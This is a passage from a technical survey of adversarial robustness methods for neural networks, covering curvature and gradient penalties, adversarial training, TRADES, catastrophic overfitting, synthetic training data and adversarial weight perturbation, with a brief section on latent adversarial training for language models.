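It may seem odd that a penalty on γ alone works at all, or that CURE does without a slope term. The reason is that a steep cross-entropy loss usually has high curvature too. For two labels and scores that are linear in the input,

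curvature = slope² × p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.99, a slope of 5 comes with a curvature of 2,475, so training can't remove the curvature without also reducing the slope. Qin and colleagues proved a version of this for any number of labels. If a quadratic approximation of the loss is accurate, the slope term is at most √(2γ/p), which is about 0.15 when p = 0.9 and γ = 0.01.

LLR did better than adversarial training in several tests. On ImageNet at 4/255, it kept 47.00% accuracy, compared with 39.70% for adversarial training. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processors, because LLR used two search steps instead of 30. The ImageNet test used only 1,000 images, but the difference in accuracy is too large to be a sampling accident. The test also left out the paper's strongest attack, which aims at every wrong label in turn, because 1,000 labels made it too slow. At 16/255, LLR kept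 only 6.1% accuracy, about the same as adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower than adversarial training's.

RobustBench lists LLR with 52.84% on CIFAR-10, almost exactly the 52.81% that Qin and colleagues measured. LLR's 14-point lead over CURE on the leaderboard exaggerates the difference between the methods, because LLR's entry uses a different network, a WideResNet-40-8. When Qin and colleagues retrained CURE on that network with their own training schedule and a smooth activation function, it reached 45.51%, which halves the gap. Both methods now score far below the leaderboard's top model, which reaches 73.71% with a much larger network and 300 million synthetic training images.

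CURE and LLR both measure the loss near training images. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proposes penalising an upper bound on the network's curvature at any input. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, this bound is the sum of the layers' own curvature bounds, so computing it takes little work. But like the product of layer bounds for AlexNet, it can be far above the network's actual curvature.

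### Why smooth activation functions help

A single ReLU unit, max(0, wx + b), has an input gradient of w when it is on and 0 when it is off. Changing b moves the point where the unit switches on, but the derivative of the input gradient with respect to b is zero wherever it exists. The derivatives used to train on a gradient penalty therefore don't capture how moving that point would change the penalty.

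Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), is a rounded version of ReLU. With z = wx + b, its input gradient is w/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which changes gradually with b. GELU and SiLU, two activation functions common in newer networks, are also smooth.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the effect on ImageNet. They replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50, briefly retrained it to recover its accuracy, and then trained copies with either an L1 gradient penalty or three-step PGD attacks. The robust accuracies below are for AutoAttack at 4/255.

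| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Changing from ReLU to GELU added 23 points to the penalised network's robust accuracy, but only one point to the adversarially trained network's. All the penalised networks used the same penalty strength, so a weaker penalty might have suited ReLU better. Even so, this may explain why earlier gradient penalties did poorly on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training with smooth activations could collapse if the optimiser didn't adapt its step sizes or started with steps that were too large.

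The benefit for adversarial training is less consistent. In tests by Qin and colleagues, softplus raised the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained network from 46.89% to 49.79%, but slightly lowered that of a network trained with TRADES. Smoothness may also matter less than low curvature. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) found in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that low-curvature activations largely prevent the common drop in robust accuracy on new images as adversarial training continues. They report that this benefit extends to low-curvature activations that aren't smooth.

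### A slope penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then applied the penalty to a Swin Transformer, a newer type of image classifier that already uses smooth activations. They minimised

0.8 × loss(x) + 1.2 × (ε/0.225) × ‖g‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The 0.225 converts the budget to the rescaled pixel values that the network receives. The first-order formula would weight the two terms equally, so they penalised the slope 1.5 times as heavily as the theory suggests.

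| Budget | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 77.78% | 77.20% |
| 1/255 | 72.04% | 72.46% |
| 2/255 | 66.20% | 67.38% |
| 4/255 | 51.58% | 56.12% |

The penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255, for 63% of the computing time. The comparison is demanding because the adversarial training followed the best ImageNet recipe of the time. The gap in robust accuracy grows with the budget, as expected of a method that relies on a linear approximation at the centre of the ball. However, the adversarially trained network was trained only on attacks at 4/255, and it might have done better at the smaller budgets if trained for them.

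The penalised network showed little sign of gradient masking. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient attacks increased their success by only 0.02 points. The network kept 63.59% accuracy on PGD examples transferred from the adversarially trained network, but 54% on PGD examples made with its own gradients.

Curvature measurements help to explain the remaining gap. At the original images, both networks had an average gradient length of 0.31, and their average largest curvatures were 0.79 and 0.75, compared with about a million for the ordinary network. Along the path of an attack, though, the penalised network's curvature and loss rose sharply above the other network's. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues instead applied the penalty at adversarial examples while fine-tuning the adversarially trained network, robust accuracy rose slightly, from 56.12% to 56.49%.

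Their CIFAR-10 results are harder to judge because the adversarially trained network used for comparison was weak. At 8/255, the penalty gave 39.60% robust and 77.74% clean accuracy, while adversarial training gave 42.05% and 69.81%. RobustBench lists a fast form of adversarial training on the same type of network with 43.21% robust and 83.34% clean accuracy, both higher than with the penalty.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried controlling the gradient's direction instead of its size. An earlier method, JARN, had trained gradients to look like images, but it collapsed under AutoAttack. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the gradients of the class scores to line up with the edges in each image, and their model kept 35.02% accuracy under attack on ImageNet. A variant that used only the absolute size of the gradient at each pixel was not robust. Its gradients satisfied the training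 objective and looked like the image, but their signs flipped rapidly from place to place.

### Input curvature in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has sought new ways to measure input curvature and ways to reduce it with less computation, but its tests provide little evidence about attacks. *The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) measures how quickly a network's derivatives grow under repeated differentiation with respect to the input. For sin(ωx), each differentiation multiplies the amplitude by ω, so the rate is log ω. The measure depends only on the function the network computes, so rescaling the weights without changing the outputs leaves it unchanged, an advantage over many flatness scores.

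Poschl also penalised the first four derivatives while training a network on MNIST. Accuracy was 99.27%, compared with 99.31% for sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that seeks flat regions of the weights. The average mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.40 to 0.29 percentage points, but training took 2.7 times as long. Poschl tested only MNIST and a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, and ran no adversarial attacks. On MNIST, networks trained with more wrong labels had lower curvature rates but made more errors, so a lower rate was not always better.

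Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, try to get low curvature with almost no extra computation by training with a large learning rate. By their account, an explicit curvature penalty takes about four times as much computation as their method. Under idealised assumptions about training near convergence, they prove that a larger learning rate leads to lower expected input curvature.

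Their experiments on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, measure the stability of attribution maps, which use input gradients to show which pixels affected an answer. Such a map is stable if the gradient changes little when the image changes. A network with a steep but constant gradient, and so no curvature, would have perfectly stable maps and still be easy to fool.

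## Training on perturbed inputs

A defender can alter the training images and train the network to give the right answer on the altered copies, instead of penalising the slope or curvature at each image. Adding random noise takes the least computation. Altering the images with the attack itself is the most effective method, but it takes several times as much computation.

### Random noise

Engineers added noise to training data to improve accuracy on new data long before anyone worried about adversarial examples. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what the noise does. Take a network with one output y(x), a target t and the error ½(y − t)². Add independent noise with mean zero and variance σ² to every input, expand y in powers of the noise, and average:

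average error ≈ ½(y(x) − t)² + ½σ²‖∇x y‖₂² + a term proportional to σ²(y(x) − t) × the sum of y's second derivatives

Adding small random noise to the inputs during training penalizes the squared slope of the network's output, because the part of the output's change that is proportional to the noise averages to zero but its square does not. The noise also adds a term that multiplies the error y − t (output minus target) by the output's second derivative. Bishop showed that this term drops out at the minimum. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the output there is almost exactly the average target for each input, so the errors average to zero. Small noise therefore acts like a Jacobian penalty but doesn't require a second backward pass.

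For a cross-entropy loss with two labels, Bishop's penalty becomes

½σ² p(1 − p) ‖∇x m‖₂²

where m and p are again the correct label's lead and probability. Like the penalty on the loss gradient, this one almost vanishes once the network is confident.

Suppose p is 0.99, so the lead is 4.6, and the lead is linear with a slope of 5. Noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 on each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values has a typical length of 1.74. It typically changes the lead by only 0.16 and raises the average loss by about 0.0001. An attacker who makes a change of the same length along the gradient lowers the lead by 8.7, which reverses the answer. Minimizing the average loss under noise therefore creates almost no pressure to remove this slope. Much stronger noise would raise the loss more, but it would also obscure the image.

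Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, tested a defence that trains the network to give similar outputs on an image and a noisy copy. On CIFAR-10, the trained network had 94.64% accuracy on clean images but only 0.15% under 20 steps of PGD. With Ross and Doshi-Velez's slope penalty, accuracy was 95.34% on clean images and 0% under attack. The high clean accuracy suggests that neither method changed the network much.

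### Finding the worst direction without a label

Noise treats all directions alike. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, proposed smoothing the network mainly in the direction where its output changes most. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, developed the method further. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart:

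D(r) = KL( p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x + r) )

Training then adds a penalty to the ordinary loss, equal to the largest value of D(r) over all changes r with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε. D does not use the correct label, so the penalty also works on unlabelled images. The word "virtual" refers to the network's current prediction, which replaces the label.

Finding the worst r takes some care, because the gradient of D is zero at r = 0, where D has its minimum. The first term that matters is the curvature, D(r) ≈ ½rᵀHr, and the worst direction is the one in which H is largest. Miyato and colleagues find it by *power iteration*, which repeatedly multiplies a random direction by H. Each multiplication stretches the parts of the direction where H is large more than the rest. In practice they use one iteration:

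1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move the image by 10⁻⁶ along d and calculate the gradient of D there. Since the gradient at the image itself is zero, the result is approximately 10⁻⁶ × Hd.
3. Rescale this gradient to length ε, and use it as r.
4. Update the weights to reduce the ordinary loss plus D(r), treating r as fixed.

This takes three backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 can change in only nine independent ways, so H is zero in all but at most nine directions of the 3,072-dimensional space. Multiplying d by H once removes its components in all the other directions, which is why a single iteration is enough.

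Miyato and colleagues also explain why training on the worst-case perturbation does more than training on random noise of the same length. The average of D over random directions depends on the sum of the curvatures in all directions, while its maximum depends only on the largest curvature. A network with a curvature of 1 in one direction and 0 in the other 3,071 has the same noise penalty as a network with a curvature of 1/3,072 in every direction, but an attacker can change the first network's output 3,072 times as much, as measured by D.

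They compared the two methods by their error rates on clean test images:

| Training data | No smoothing | Random directions | Virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, all labels | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | – | 18.56% | 14.87% |

The advantage is largest when labels are scarce, because the penalty makes the network less likely to change its answer in the middle of a cluster of similar images. These figures show that smoothing in the worst direction improves ordinary accuracy, but they do not measure robust accuracy. A single step based on the curvature at the original image is also a much weaker search than PGD.

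### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* runs a real attack on each training image and trains the network on the result. Goodfellow's group did this with FGSM in 2014. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its standard form, a minimum over the weights of a maximum over the changes:

minimise over w the average of [ the largest loss(x + r, y; w) over all r with ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε ]

If the inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed change can fool the network on that image. Training alternates between an inner loop that attacks and an outer loop that learns:

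1. Take a batch of images and pick a random starting point in the ball around each.
2. Run PGD for a fixed number of steps with the weights held still.
3. Calculate the weight gradient at the resulting images, with their original labels, and update the weights.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated network.

Step 3 treats the worst change r as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this by showing that the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary weight gradient calculated at the worst-case input. The theorem requires a smooth loss and an exact maximum. The loss of a ReLU network is not smooth, and PGD only approximates the maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

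With k attack steps, each update takes k + 1 forward and backward passes instead of one. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10, so their training took about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, put that network's training time at 4,966 minutes, or more than three days. With a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a faster schedule, they ran seven-step training in 69 minutes and reached 50.69% accuracy under PGD. Much of the original training time therefore came from the larger network, higher-precision arithmetic and slower schedule.

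Robustness also takes a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, even though they learned to classify well with ordinary training. A boundary that keeps a ball around each image on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that only separates the images. The superposition account also predicts that robust networks need to be larger.

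### TRADES

Plain adversarial training replaces the clean image with the attacked one, so a single loss has to produce both accuracy and smoothness. Zhang and colleagues separated the two aims in a method called TRADES. Take two labels, +1 and −1, and let the network answer with the sign of its score f(x). An input counts as a robust error in two cases that cannot overlap. Either the network is wrong on the input itself, or it is right there but wrong somewhere else in the ball:

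robust error = natural error + boundary error

Neither quantity has a useful gradient, because each input counts as either 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace each with a smooth upper bound. Let φ be a decreasing, nonnegative function with φ(0) ≥ 1, such as φ(z) = log₂(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The network is wrong on x when f(x)y ≤ 0, and φ(f(x)y) is then at least 1. A boundary error requires some x′ in the ball where the score has the opposite sign or is zero, so that f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0. The largest value of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) over the ball is then also at least 1, for any positive λ. Adding the two bounds gives the quantity to minimise:

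φ(f(x)y) + the largest φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) over all x′ in B(x, ε)

For more than two labels, with β = 1/λ, this becomes

loss(x, y; w) + β × the largest L(f(x), f(x′)) over all x′ in B(x, ε)

where L is the cross-entropy between the network's outputs at x and at x′. The first term is the ordinary training loss, and it buys accuracy. The second buys smoothness. It does not contain the label y, and it falls when the network gives the same answer throughout the ball, even if that answer is wrong. A network that confidently answers "cat" for every picture brings it to zero. As in virtual adversarial training, the second term has no gradient at the original image, so the inner loop starts from a point with a little random noise added.

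Raising β moves the network from accuracy towards smoothness. Zhang and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 20 steps of PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in accuracy under attack. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2 points, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 6.0. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point over the same range of β, while accuracy under attack rises from 91.09% to 95.65%.

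Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which the conflict is unavoidable. Inputs lie on a line, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. The best possible classifier makes no natural errors, but an adversary can move any input into a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a natural error and a robust error of 50%. Because the correct label changes within the allowed perturbation, the altered inputs are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The example shows what happens when the allowed perturbation is too large for the task, but it doesn't explain why CIFAR-10 networks lose accuracy at 8/255, where a person would still give the same answer.

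On the larger WideResNet-34-10, TRADES with β = 6 kept 56.61% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 56.43% under 1,000 steps, so a longer gradient search found few additional errors.

### When single-step training collapses

Training on FGSM examples takes two passes per update instead of eight, but it can fail abruptly. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM steps of 8/255 from the original image, and it had 85.18% accuracy on clean images but 0.00% under PGD. Starting each step from a random point in the ball raised accuracy under PGD to 44.01%, and lengthening the step to 10/255 raised it to 46.06%, after 12 minutes of training. With a step of 16/255, accuracy under PGD was again 0.00%.

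They named this failure *catastrophic overfitting*, because the network learns to resist the one attack it trains on and nothing else. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a ResNet-18 through the collapse, which happened around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training images):

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
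| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

*Gradient alignment* is the average cosine similarity between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point η away in the same ball:

cos( ∇x loss(x), ∇x loss(x + η) )

It is 1 for a linear loss, whose gradient points the same way throughout the ball.

FGSM finds the worst change only if the loss is close to linear. Suppose the loss along the path of the FGSM step is 12s(1 − s), where s runs from 0 at the original image to 1 at the corner of the ball. The gradient at the image points straight at the corner, but the loss is 0 at both ends of the path and 3 halfway along. PGD takes shorter steps, so it stops near the middle and finds the error. Single-step training uses the harmless example at the corner, so it doesn't correct the error. A network trained this way can therefore lower its training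 loss by curving the loss surface instead of flattening it.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a shallow network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse. They could not find a responsible filter in deep networks.

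Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues had suggested that it makes the training examples more varied. But PGD training worked equally well when Andriushchenko and Flammarion pushed every example to a corner of the ball, with 50.64% accuracy compared with 50.48%, so variety was not essential. They argue instead that a random start helps by shortening the change to the input, because a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Taking a step of 10/255 from a random point and clipping the result to the ball produces a change with the same average length as a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. Plain FGSM training with steps of 7/255 reached 45.35% accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start. Both runs used early stopping to avoid a collapse.

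A random start is therefore only a partial remedy. It failed completely at a budget of 10/255, and even at smaller budgets it can stop working if training runs longer. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

### Keeping the gradient aligned

If loss of alignment causes the collapse, then preserving alignment should prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added this penalty, which they call GradAlign, to FGSM training:

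λ × (1 − cos( ∇x loss(x), ∇x loss(x + η) ))

Unlike the curvature penalty in CURE, it does not depend on the length of the gradient. The loss can be arbitrarily steep, provided that the gradient points in the same direction across the ball. FGSM then reliably finds the worst perturbation, and training on FGSM examples reduces the steepness.

They trained and tested networks at two budgets, without early stopping, and averaged accuracy under 50-step PGD over five runs:

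| Training method | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets, which is good evidence for the explanation. It is less useful for saving computation, because its penalty needs double backpropagation and makes training about three times as slow as plain FGSM training. Two-step PGD needs only three passes to FGSM's two, and at 8/255 it was also slightly more accurate than GradAlign. GradAlign's advantage appears at 16/255, where two-step PGD collapsed in some runs.

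At 8/255, AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 44.54% for GradAlign and 42.80% for the random start. Both accuracies fell by two to three points, so there is little sign that GradAlign's penalty merely hid the gradient.

The ImageNet results are less clear. FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so there was no collapse for GradAlign to prevent. At 6/255, training with a random start fell to 0.1% while plain FGSM training kept 20.6%, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 pattern. This may have been chance, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't repeat the runs, which required too much computation.

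### What happens in the weights

Gradient alignment describes the collapse in the space of images. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked it in the weights by saving a ResNet-18 every few dozen batches. The collapse took about 75 batches, though it looks sudden from one epoch to the next. Starting 200 to 300 batches earlier, the direction of the training attack diverged from that of PGD, and the cosine similarity between them fell from 0.79 to 0.32 before robustness dropped. This order supports the view that the search direction fails first.

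Pan also saved a running average of the weights, as many training recipes do. While the current weights lost their robustness, the averaged weights kept 44 to 46% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69 to 77% of the robustness. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does not correct the drift.

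This is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's observation that accuracy under FGSM doubles during the collapse, which should reduce the training loss considerably. The softened target labels in Pan's recipe may explain part of the discrepancy, because they keep the loss well above zero even for a perfect network and so make any change smaller as a percentage.

As a remedy, Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on a small set of held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. The timing of the reset matters a great deal. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final robust accuracy of 50.61%, while a threshold of ten points triggered the reset one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and led to a final accuracy of 7.94%.

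Pan combined this rule with a single-step method that also penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images. AutoAttack results for networks of the same size, trained without extra images, were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% |
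| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% |

Pan's method matches the best multi-step result in the comparison in about half the time. The output penalty accounts for most of this result, since the reset took effect in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and in none of the CIFAR-100 runs. The reset also can't fix plain FGSM training, where the running average drifts along with the weights. Four runs without a collapse are too few to rule one out, because a method that collapsed in half its runs would still complete four without a collapse one time in 16.

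Other recent explanations focus on what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsing network almost completely forgets the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger pattern. The FGSM pattern would be the trigger in this case. Both explanations are compatible with a loss of local linearity, because a network that recognises the FGSM pattern can classify an input correctly at the corner of the ball but incorrectly at points between the original input and that corner.

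Researchers have proposed more remedies as well as more explanations. *SORA* (2026) sorts many of the remedies by whether they add randomness to the attack or adjust its step size during training. Both kinds are meant to keep a low-compute attack from becoming predictable or overshooting.

### More training images

RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group at 44.04% robust accuracy and TRADES at 53.08%. Both are WideResNet-34-10s, so network size does not explain the nine-point improvement, although TRADES used a slightly smaller perturbation budget of 7.9/255. The large gains since TRADES have come mostly from bigger networks and more training images.

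TRADES' smoothness term needs no labels, and unlabelled pictures are easy to collect. By the end of 2019, a network trained with additional unlabelled images had reached 59.53%. Researchers then turned to images made by generative models. The leaderboard contains several versions of one large network, WideResNet-70-16, which makes it possible to compare training sets without a change of architecture:

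| Training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| With extra images from outside CIFAR-10 | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| With 1 million generated images | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| With 100 million generated images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| With 50 million images from a better diffusion model | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

A modified architecture trained with 50 million generated images reached 71.07% later in 2023, about 2.6 points below the current record of 73.71%.

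The quality of the generated images seems to matter more than their number. On the smaller WideResNet-28-10, training with 20 million images from the 2023 diffusion model gave 67.31% robust accuracy, while 100 million images from an older model gave 63.38%. Training recipes also improved between the two results, so the images may not explain the whole difference.

Clean accuracy also rose with robust accuracy, from 85.29% to 93.25%. Much of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training is therefore due to having too few examples. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a network that must correctly classify every point in a ball around each image has more to learn from them than an ordinary network does. The shortage is worse on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class. RobustBench lists the same large network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 as 30.03% without additional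 images and 42.66% with 50 million generated ones.

Work from 2026 mostly tries to make small networks more robust, and the accuracies it reports under attack are far below the record. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* adds a module that rescales a network's internal activations. On a ResNet-18, the module raised accuracy from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack and from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20-step PGD. PGD is the weaker attack, and the gain against it was about three times as large, so part of that gain probably comes from making PGD's search harder.

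### Text and internal activations

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can replace one token with another but can't move it by 3%, so there is no small ball around a sentence to search with gradients. The model's first operation, however, is to convert each token into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and these numbers can change gradually. Adversarial training for text therefore usually applies the change there:

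minimise over w the average of [ the largest loss(e(x) + r, y; w) over all r with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε ]

where e(x) is the sequence of embeddings. The inner and outer loops work as they do for images. The correct answer y can be a category, such as whether a review is favourable, or the text that the model should produce.

*Latent adversarial training* applies the same idea inside the network, adding r to the activations of a hidden layer and training the model to behave correctly despite it. Developers can use it to strengthen a chatbot's safety training. The inner loop searches for a change in the activations that would make the model comply with a request it should refuse, and the outer loop trains the model to refuse anyway. A model that refused everything would also satisfy this safety objective, so training usually includes ordinary conversations as well, which serve the same purpose as the accuracy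 term in TRADES.

Pixel values have a fixed scale, but when training perturbs embeddings or activations instead, the network can learn larger ones. This makes a perturbation of length ε relatively smaller without making the model any more robust. Normalising the embeddings or activations, or setting ε in proportion to their size, prevents this.

The ball also matches real attacks less closely. Most points near an embedding do not correspond to any token, so some of the training teaches the model to resist changes that no text could cause. A real substitution, meanwhile, may move the embedding well outside the ball. Training in a hidden layer has a similar problem, since the layers below it may turn a modest change in the text into a large change in the activations. A low loss inside the ball is therefore weak evidence of robustness to text attacks, and a fair test has to attack the trained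 model with actual words.

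## Flat loss landscapes in the weights

Adversarial training smooths the loss around the training images, but a network that resists attacks on those images can still fail against attacks on new ones. Several methods try to narrow this gap by also making the loss flat in the weights, so that it stays low when the weights are slightly perturbed. This flatness helps the robustness gained from adversarial training generalize to new images. It is much less clear whether flatness makes a network robust without adversarial training.

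### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image classifiers can usually train for a long time without getting worse on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarially trained networks do get worse. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry's group, reducing the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, the error on test images under ten-step PGD fell to 43.2%. Further training kept lowering the robust loss on the training images, but the robust test error rose to 51.4% by the end.

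Rice and colleagues named this *robust overfitting*. It is gradual, unlike the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training, and also affects networks trained on strong, multi-step attacks. Robust error rose by 6.6 points on SVHN (photographed house numbers), 6.7 points on CIFAR-100, and 22.8 points on ImageNet at 4/255.

Robust accuracy can be much higher on training images than on test images. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and measured 84% robust accuracy on the training images and 43% on the test images. With ordinary training, the gap in clean accuracy stays below ten points.

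The simplest remedy is *early stopping*, which means keeping the version of the network that had the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached a robust error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES against the same kind of attack. TRADES also depended on early stopping, and its robust error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. Much of the progress credited to new training methods therefore came from choosing the right epoch. Researchers chose that epoch using the test images in these comparisons, so all the figures are slightly optimistic.

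Rice and colleagues tried other standard remedies, including penalties on the size of the weights, masking part of each image and blending pairs of images. None did better than early stopping alone. Training on additional unlabelled images could do better, but only at certain epochs. A smoother learning-rate schedule made the error curve smoother but did not prevent the overfitting.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

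The loss surface for new images differs a little from the surface for training images, so the weights that minimise the training loss lie slightly away from the best weights for new images. Flatness might help because, on a flat surface, this displacement raises the loss only a little.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the loss landscape becomes less flat during robust overfitting. They moved a network's weights along a random direction and measured the adversarial loss at each point, running PGD again on the altered network. Earlier studies had found no clear link, but they had reused adversarial examples built for the original network, which underestimates the altered network's loss. With new examples for each altered network, the landscape stayed flat until robust test accuracy peaked, then grew sharper as the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images widened.

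Their method, *adversarial weight perturbation* (AWP), trains for flatness directly. Let v be a change to the weights, and let v_l and w_l be the parts of v and w that belong to layer l. AWP solves

minimise over w the largest value, over v, of the average of [ the largest loss(x + r, y; w + v) over all r with ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε ]

subject to ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖ for every layer l

For each batch of images, training goes through these steps:

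1. Run ten steps of PGD on each image with the weights held still.
2. Hold the attacked images still and calculate the weight gradient of their average loss. Move each layer's weights up this gradient, and shorten the move if it is longer than γ times the layer's own norm.
3. Calculate the weight gradient again at the disturbed weights w + v, and use it for an ordinary training update.
4. Subtract v, so that the next batch starts from undisturbed weights.

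With γ = 0.005, the weights of a layer with a norm of 20 can move by at most 0.1. The limit is scaled to each layer because layers differ in size and rescaling them can leave the network's output unchanged. The extra step adds only about 8% to the training time, since PGD already needs ten passes per batch.

The input attack looks for the worst change to each image separately, while AWP applies one weight change to the whole batch and so tests how the network as a whole reacts. The direction of the weight change matters as much as direction does for images. Random weight changes had to be about 200 times as large as AWP's to flatten the loss surface to a similar degree, and at that size they disrupted training and lowered robust accuracy.

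On a WideResNet-34-10, adding AWP to TRADES raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.08% to 56.17% and clean accuracy from 84.65% to 85.36%. Robust accuracy rose less for plain adversarial training, from 52.60% to 54.04%. For a method that already trained on extra unlabelled images, it rose only half a point, from 59.53% to 60.05%. This small gain would make sense if AWP works mainly by reducing overfitting, because extra images also reduce it.

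AWP helps most when training is not stopped early. On a ResNet-18, accuracy under 20-step PGD at the last epoch was 44.44% without AWP and 54.73% with it. The best accuracy at any epoch rose much less, from 52.79% to 55.39%, in a run with half the weight-perturbation budget γ. Raising γ to 0.02 flattened the loss surface further, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images because the network could no longer fit its training data well.

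Researchers can apply the same technique to proxy models, which are networks trained to predict an objective that is hard to measure, before searching for inputs with high predicted values.

### Measuring flatness despite rescaling

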